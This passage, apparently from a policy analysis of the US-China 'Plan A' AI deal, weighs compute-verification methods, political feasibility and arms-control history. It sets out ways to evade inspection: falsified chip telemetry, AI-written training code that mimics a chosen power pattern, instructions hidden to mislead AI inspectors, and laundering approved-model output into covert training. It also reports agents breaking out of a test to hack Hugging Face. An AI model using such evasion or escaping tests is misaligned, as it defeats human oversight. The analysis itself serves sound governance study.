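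Other researchers are trying to avoid full proofs. Anchuri and colleagues have the owner commit to a record of each calculation and then reveal randomly chosen parts of it. They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, for which full proofs take minutes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also argues for lighter methods, because inspectors would check a computation only in exceptional cases if each proof took 803 seconds. Such infrequent checks might be enough for a treaty that uses random sampling.

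Proofs can also fail because of programming errors. According to the supplement, mistakes in earlier systems let people prove false statements without anyone noticing. Inspectors would need to test the software thoroughly before relying on it, and they might never be certain they had found every flaw.

### Checks built into the chips

Plan A gives little attention to methods that rely on chips to report what they are doing. Many modern processors have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, which can sign a statement about the program it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that AI companies could comply by adapting existing technology if a regulator required them to run their models this way within two to three years.

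That could work well for domestic regulation. The reviewer thinks it is a poor basis for a treaty, because researchers keep finding ways to break these secure areas and China might suspect Nvidia of helping an American data centre to forge statements. Cankaya also thinks that rival countries shouldn't have to trust each other's complex chips. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. New chips designed for inspection would have the same problem and might take six to ten years to develop and certify.

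Chips can also report their power use, temperature and memory activity, which differ between inference and training. But an owner who controls a chip can falsify its reports. Inspectors could measure power and heat from outside, but the reviewer got an AI to write a training program whose power use roughly followed a chosen pattern. These measurements may help catch careless violations, but they wouldn't stop a government that had prepared for them.

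### Approved work that helps forbidden training

All four methods are better at detecting forbidden computations than forbidden purposes. Running a finished model can be part of training the next one, as it is in *AI 2027*. A government could use approved models in its whitesites to produce training material, then use that material to train a new model on hidden chips. If an inspector repeated the whitesite work, the results would match, because the data centre had run an approved model.

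The supplement describes a version of this problem. The secret project would improve fastest if it could also load its updated weights back into the whitesites. The list of approved weights, the limits on incoming data and the memory wipes should all make that harder, but they wouldn't stop the project from using material written by already approved models.

Cankaya considers the covert use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and designs his system with it in mind. Catching it requires judging what the models are doing, so an AI inspector inside the sealed room would read the sampled questions and answers and report anything suspicious. The researchers Hausenloy and Li have built an early version that tries to tell training from inference using measurements of power, temperature and memory.

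AI inspectors would be useful, but they would make more mistakes than a comparison of hashes. An owner could try to mislead them with instructions hidden in the text, and a false accusation would be hard to disprove without showing people the conversation. The inspectors would also read large numbers of private messages, even if their reports were very short. Plan A therefore involves a choice between stronger privacy and stronger enforcement. Traffic caps and compartmentalisation would protect privacy much better, but they could enforce only a ban on training.

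### Whether the equipment could be ready in one to two years

Alexander's estimate of one to two years is for what he calls "very-near-future technology" in *Introducing Plan A*. He has recommended grants to organisations building it, so he knows the work well but also has a reason to be hopeful.

The table compares how far each method had got by mid-2026.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Main cost | What might leak | Evidence so far |
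|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cap | How much data passes between racks | Models load slowly | Traffic volume | Prototype on four chips |
| Memory wipe | That memory holds nothing else | 43 minutes to 24 hours per wipe | Almost nothing | Small tests, scaled up |
| Replay on the inspector's hardware | Which program ran | Around 1 per cent of hardware | Methods and conversations | Prototype taps and replay software |
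| Replay on the owner's hardware | That each job was small | Similar | Very little | A detailed proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That an approved model gave the answer | Thousands to a million times the original work | The model's general design | Models of up to 13 billion parameters |

Research published in 2025 gave more reason to think inspection was possible than to think it would be ready soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concluded that workable approaches existed and that early research could reduce their costs and security risks. It predicted that AI in weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder to verify than some other kinds of AI activity. But researchers had hardly studied how to combine the methods so that they covered one another's weaknesses, and had yet to examine many practical questions.

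Cankaya, who works on technical governance at MIRI, has since tried to fill that gap with a complete design. He wants it to use existing parts, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth. Stock exchanges and armed forces already use network taps, which supports his view that much of the equipment can be adapted from existing technology.

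However, his paper is a working draft, and he asks engineers to find its mistakes. He thinks a treaty would probably need a tap that uses simple, fixed circuits to remove hidden signals from network traffic, but nobody has built one yet. He also leaves open how to install the taps and power them securely, and what would happen if the two countries' processors disagreed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he says engineers still have to find out whether factories could make the equipment fast enough.

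If each tap covers 300 chips and each chip is worth 2 H100e, the world's 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 would need about 330,000 taps, in addition to the sealed rooms and traffic limiters. A factory could probably make that many simple devices within a year or two, but only after engineers had settled on a design.

According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a hashing tap, Amodo Design has graded 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's recording and replay method needs. Four were active, six hadn't started and seven weren't on track. Amodo also rated memory wipes as uncertain. These grades are strong evidence that the equipment was more than two years from completion in 2026, although more money might quickly change that.

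Interest in the field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, which covered recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and physical sensors. By IFP's optimistic count, about 50 people work on verification, so many attendees probably had other main jobs. They could be valuable recruits, since Cankaya says a lack of people is partly holding the research back.

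One to two years is therefore plausible for a basic system, if governments fund it seriously and accept some risk of cheating. It would probably include traffic caps, taps and some replay, and leave zero-knowledge proofs for later. One to two years looks too short for a system that could withstand a national intelligence service, because skilled attackers would need time to search for weaknesses and engineers would need more time to fix them. A pilot like the one IFP recommends would show much more than another paper design.

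Plan A's dates allow for some delay. Engineers who started when the plan came out would have more than three years before its full regime begins in 2030, while those who waited until the 2029 deal would have about a year.

Inspectors also wouldn't need everything at once. A reply to a comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* treats checking inference and checking training as separate tasks. During the six-month halt in 2029, data centres may run only existing models, which is easier to check and is what most prototypes address. When companies resume training under the capability ceiling, their racks will need the fast connections that the traffic cap removes. Inspectors will then have to record huge training updates inside the data centre, or treat an entire training site as one sealed unit and account for everything that enters and leaves it. Engineers know much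 less about how to do that, and in the scenario they have to get it working within about a year of the deal.

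## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree and keep the agreement

Inspection equipment is useful only if each government is willing to accept inspections by the other. *AI 2040* assumes that American leaders choose well, but it has to explain why China would sign.

### Why China might sign

*Introducing Plan A* argues that China would agree to a deal mainly because it is losing the AI race. It says Chinese leaders expect the United States to win if the race continues, so a deal that forces a tie would leave them better off. It says they also share many American worries, including that AI is moving too fast, that it is disrupting society, and that nobody can rule out human extinction.

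The tie would be worth a great deal to China. Tom Davidson cites the plan's figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's compute and China has 8 per cent. By 2040 they have 35 and 20 per cent, so China goes from a tenth of American compute to more than half. Chinese companies can also read all the American research.

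In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that this would be enough. The Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its security. Its leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one monitored by foreign inspectors. He says the plan's FAQ predicts that the Party will change its mind once the stakes become clear, and objects that this mistakes a difference in priorities for a lack of information.

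That is a fair criticism of the FAQ, but the argument about a tie only requires Chinese leaders to expect to lose, not to fear AI. That expectation could change, since China's best models were only about six and a half months behind America's in late 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Chinese models to have comparable capabilities soon. If Beijing thinks it can catch up without a deal, an enforced tie will seem much less attractive.

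The AI Futures Project also wrote short scenarios in which the United States chooses other plans. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that negotiations fail in these scenarios because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. He evidently expects Washington to be at least as big an obstacle as Beijing.

### Why the United States might sign

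In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but the act changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 election, partly because it is disrupting many professions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even if current trends slowed, AI companies might by then be spending more than the entire American military budget on data centres.

Further shocks help convince the government that it is losing control. Alexander calls them "Mythos moments", after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which prompted a White House response in 2026. Analysts keep telling the president that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so he proposes that both countries slow down together.

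Kokotajlo thinks the leading country has a better reason to hold back on AI than it had with nuclear weapons. He considers it more likely than not that a country's AIs would turn on it under current conditions, while its warheads are extremely unlikely to explode by accident. A superintelligence would also be very good at helping a president win a struggle for power at home, which nuclear weapons couldn't do, so members of Congress who don't trust the president have their own reason to want a deal.

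Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One possible rule would require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and development. The politicians most hostile to China say that America must not act until China does. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing American research would slow China too.

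Regulating at home first would also give American inspectors practice and show Beijing that Washington was serious. But the United States would then have less to offer in negotiations. A law that tightened the limits only if China accepted similar ones would keep some of this leverage.

### How likely the authors think it is

Kokotajlo now gives Plan A an 18 per cent chance, up from 15 per cent, according to Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare on 3 August 2026. He raised it after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also cut the chance of Plan D, in which companies race without slowing down, from 30 to 20 per cent. Only three of those ten percentage points went to Plan A. The incident seems to have convinced him that governments will probably do something, but he is much less convinced that they will make this deal.

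80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, while Friedman reports 3 to 15 per cent for individual authors. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the two countries making the deal at 18 per cent. The project gives the deal about an even chance of lasting a decade, so his estimate implies about a 9 per cent chance that they will make it and keep it working that long.

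### How a bigger American lead affects the bargaining

Like the consolidation laws Marsh discussed, any measure that widens the US lead gives China more reason to negotiate and the United States less reason. A simple model shows how these effects combine.

Suppose a race has a probability *d* of ending in a disaster that ruins both countries. If there is no disaster, the United States wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise China does. Under a deal, the probability of disaster is *c*, and the United States gets a share *s* of the benefits. The United States prefers the deal if

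(1 − *c*) × *s* > (1 − *d*) × *p*

and China prefers it if

(1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*) > (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*)

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A. The table uses that figure for *c* and shows which American shares both countries would prefer to a race.

| Chance of disaster in a race | American share, if the US has a 60 per cent chance of winning | American share, if the US has an 80 per cent chance of winning |
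|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 35 to 76 per cent | 47 to 88 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 49 to 67 per cent | 66 to 84 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 56 to 62 per cent | 75 to 81 per cent |
| 10 per cent | No deal | No deal |

In this model, a bigger US lead doesn't make a deal easier or harder to find, because China will accept less but the United States demands correspondingly more. A deal becomes easier if both governments think racing is more dangerous, or if they can make the deal itself safer.

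The model does not include the important possibility that both countries are too optimistic about winning. If the United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 40 per cent, they can agree only if both put the chance of disaster above 29 per cent. A public, undeniable lead might help a little by making China's estimate more realistic.

Several critics think the two countries' demands can't be reconciled. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Yishan expects China to accept equality with America but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. Prakash adds that America will insist on staying ahead. Friedman notes that the concessions Beijing would most want, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal.

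In the table, the United States would accept an equal split if it thought a race had a 50 per cent chance of disaster, but at 20 per cent it would want well over half. These critics are therefore probably right about a president who considers racing only moderately dangerous. Mowshowitz concedes that terms would be hard to find. But he says that many peace treaties contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed, and that the two countries might find a way because there would be so much to gain from this deal.

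### The case for keeping the lead

Some people would rather keep America's lead because they fear a Chinese victory more than a race. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably produce a single global dictator. Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States in chips and algorithms. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today, helped by its industrial strength.

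Davidson doesn't consider this objection decisive. He thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. But he would like to see versions that keep the balance of AI power closer to what it is now.

The United States could also use its lead to do some safety work without a deal. With a lead of around six months, Plan C would give researchers only a few months for this work. Plan B would give them more time by holding China back, with measures ranging from very strict export controls to military strikes.

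The appeal of these plans depends largely on how long it takes to align a superintelligence. If three months were enough, the United States could do the work alone and wouldn't have to trust China. Kokotajlo finds a three-month timeline absurd. He expects developers will have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence, and thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough with only human researchers.

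Keeping the lead and preparing for a deal are compatible for a while, and IFP recommends doing both. They conflict later, when a president has to decide whether to give up some of the lead in exchange for inspections.

### Whether politicians would see the problem this way

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog admires the plan but thinks it does not state its political assumptions. The commenter argues that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a candidate would connect them only if they believed the two countries were racing towards superintelligence. Even an issue that politicians agree is important may not determine what they do. For example, the commenter considers China America's most important foreign-policy challenge, yet the United States has recently gone to war with Iran and intervened in Venezuela.

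The researcher Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, has nearly the opposite worry, that the AI Futures Project is spreading a harmful belief that the two countries are in a race someone can win. He thinks the project might do better to say that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. Kokotajlo admits that Ngo may be right, but says he wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believe. Mowshowitz thinks those policymakers would dismiss a plan that ignored the rivalry.

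Vitalik Buterin suggests that people who disagree about superintelligence could choose warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and agree to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Those who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology could accept this because they don't expect the signs to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

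The commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog also thinks a frightened government might take over the AI companies. In the scenario, presidential candidates compete to offer increasingly dramatic ideas. The commenter argues that nationalisation would beat most of them because it is simple and many voters dislike the companies. The United States once banned alcohol, so drastic measures are possible. The commenter also argues that a government that believed in superintelligence wouldn't leave it in private hands, and one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China.

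Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several leading companies in one country are still "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government might nationalise them all. Plan A is supposed to reduce this danger by helping companies in other countries catch up. But that would take years, and the temptation to nationalise would be strongest around 2029, when nearly all the leading companies would still be American. Nationalisation wouldn't prevent a deal with China, and might make it easier for Washington to open its data centres. But it would remove much of the protection against concentrated power that distinguishes Plan A from the consolidation in *AI 2027*.

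Even leaders who wanted the whole plan might be unable to carry it out. Friedman argues that the plan requires America to command industry the way China does, and China to be as open as America. Courts, Congress and state governments can delay an American president, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The Chinese government can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are also important to chipmaking, and would want something in return for cooperating.

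Mowshowitz's best counterexample is Covid. Governments shut businesses, told people to stay at home and handed out trillions of dollars, all of which would have sounded ridiculous a few months earlier. This is good evidence that politicians can act quickly in a crisis, but weaker evidence that they could cooperate with a rival for eleven years, since most Covid measures were domestic and ended much sooner.

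Friedman would begin with narrow promises, limited inspections and concessions that either country could reverse. Marsh proposes a similar first agreement. Such agreements would let each government see how the other behaves before it had to risk much, but they might take too long if superintelligence is only a few years away.

### How long arms-control agreements have lasted

Supporters of Plan A don't assume that the deal would last for ever. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander uses the history of arms control to argue that people should do what they need to within a decade or two. He cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme.

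| Agreement | In operation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| START | December 1994 to December 2009 | It expired after its planned 15 years |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it later expired |
| Iran nuclear agreement | January 2016 to May 2018 | The United States withdrew after a change of president |

There was a gap of 14 months between START and its replacement. Under Plan A, a gap that long could be disastrous.

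Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, writes that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms-control treaties. Some strategists had come to see agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as too restrictive. Both treaties still lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew.

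Four of these five agreements lasted at least ten years. All five operated for a combined total of about 90 years, counting New START only until its suspension. Four of them, all except the original START, ended early or broke down, which is one failure every 22 or 23 years. At that rate, a new agreement would have about a 36 per cent chance of failing within a decade. The sample is tiny and includes only agreements that have ended, so the true failure rate for arms control agreements may be lower. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about 50 per cent is more pessimistic than this record.

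Some pessimism is reasonable, because Plan A would have to survive much faster changes in the balance of power. Alexander calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started equal, and America's grew by 150 per cent a year while China's grew by 100 per cent, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. The plan limits economic growth partly to prevent this. But negotiators would have to keep adjusting the limits, and any country that expected to fall behind would have a reason to leave.

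Cheating would also be more tempting, because a secret superintelligence might let one country defeat everyone else, whereas a few extra warheads wouldn't have let Russia defeat the United States. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive American elections in 2032 and 2036. Senate approval wouldn't guarantee this, since President Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate.

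Kokotajlo prefers to compare the deal to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in World War II. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government talking constantly and settling problems as they arise, much as the two allies planned campaigns together while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. That may be a better way to run a complicated deal than relying on a fixed text. But the wartime alliance lasted only about four years and fell apart soon after the common enemy lost. For Plan A to last, both governments would have to keep fearing uncontrolled AI through several years in which nothing terrible happened.

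### What would happen if the deal broke down

The "dry tinder" problem would get worse the longer the deal lasted. Davidson calculates that Plan A would increase the world's compute about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040.

He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure of around three times. The table applies both estimates to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

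| Year in which the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if tenfold compute triples the speed | Duration if it makes it five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4 to 5 days | 14 hours |

Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and a cheating country could start using those algorithms almost immediately. If inspectors needed a few days to confirm a violation, they might be too late.

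Plan A relies on the threat to destroy the new data centres, but Davidson suspects that neither country would carry it out. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Each country would keep the chips it had stored from before the deal. China would then have a tenth as much compute as America, down from more than half, and would be less likely to win a race.

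A country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild its data centres, so the other country would have to destroy the factories and robots too. By then they would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence might here stop a government from punishing a country that cheats.

Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two countries' economies before anyone checked the evidence. It seems too dangerous unless people are already confident that the AIs are aligned, and the deal is meant to give them time to become confident.

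Kokotajlo replies that destruction is a last resort. Countries that feared a sudden race might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and he thinks kill switches would be less likely than missile strikes to start a world war. He also says Plan A could work without the switches, though at greater risk.

Davidson leans towards a different approach, in which countries would stop building chip factories and data centres and slowly improve their software instead. If this proved unsafe, they could switch to adding chips. Switching the other way would be much harder, because they would have to destroy valuable data centres. That is a strong argument for limiting chips at first. But better software could leak to covert projects, and Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

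MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop AI development altogether. The AI Futures Project calls that option Plan S, for "shut it all down", and is sympathetic to it but thinks a complete halt would be even harder to agree on and unlikely to last.

### What the two countries had done by autumn 2026

Soon after *Plan A* came out in July 2026, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the signers wanted the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter, which he found very encouraging because companies had previously seemed committed to racing. The letter is good evidence that opinion inside the companies was changing, but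 as he describes it, it doesn't set out how countries would check on one another.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024 but made no meaningful progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who mainly wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

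In September 2026, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a new dialogue on superintelligence. The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These arrangements could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but they don't let either country inspect the other's chips or data centres. IFP wants the negotiators to discuss verification, but the two governments haven't announced any agreement on it. If both governments send engineers who can compare inspection equipment, the talks will already have gone further than those in Geneva.
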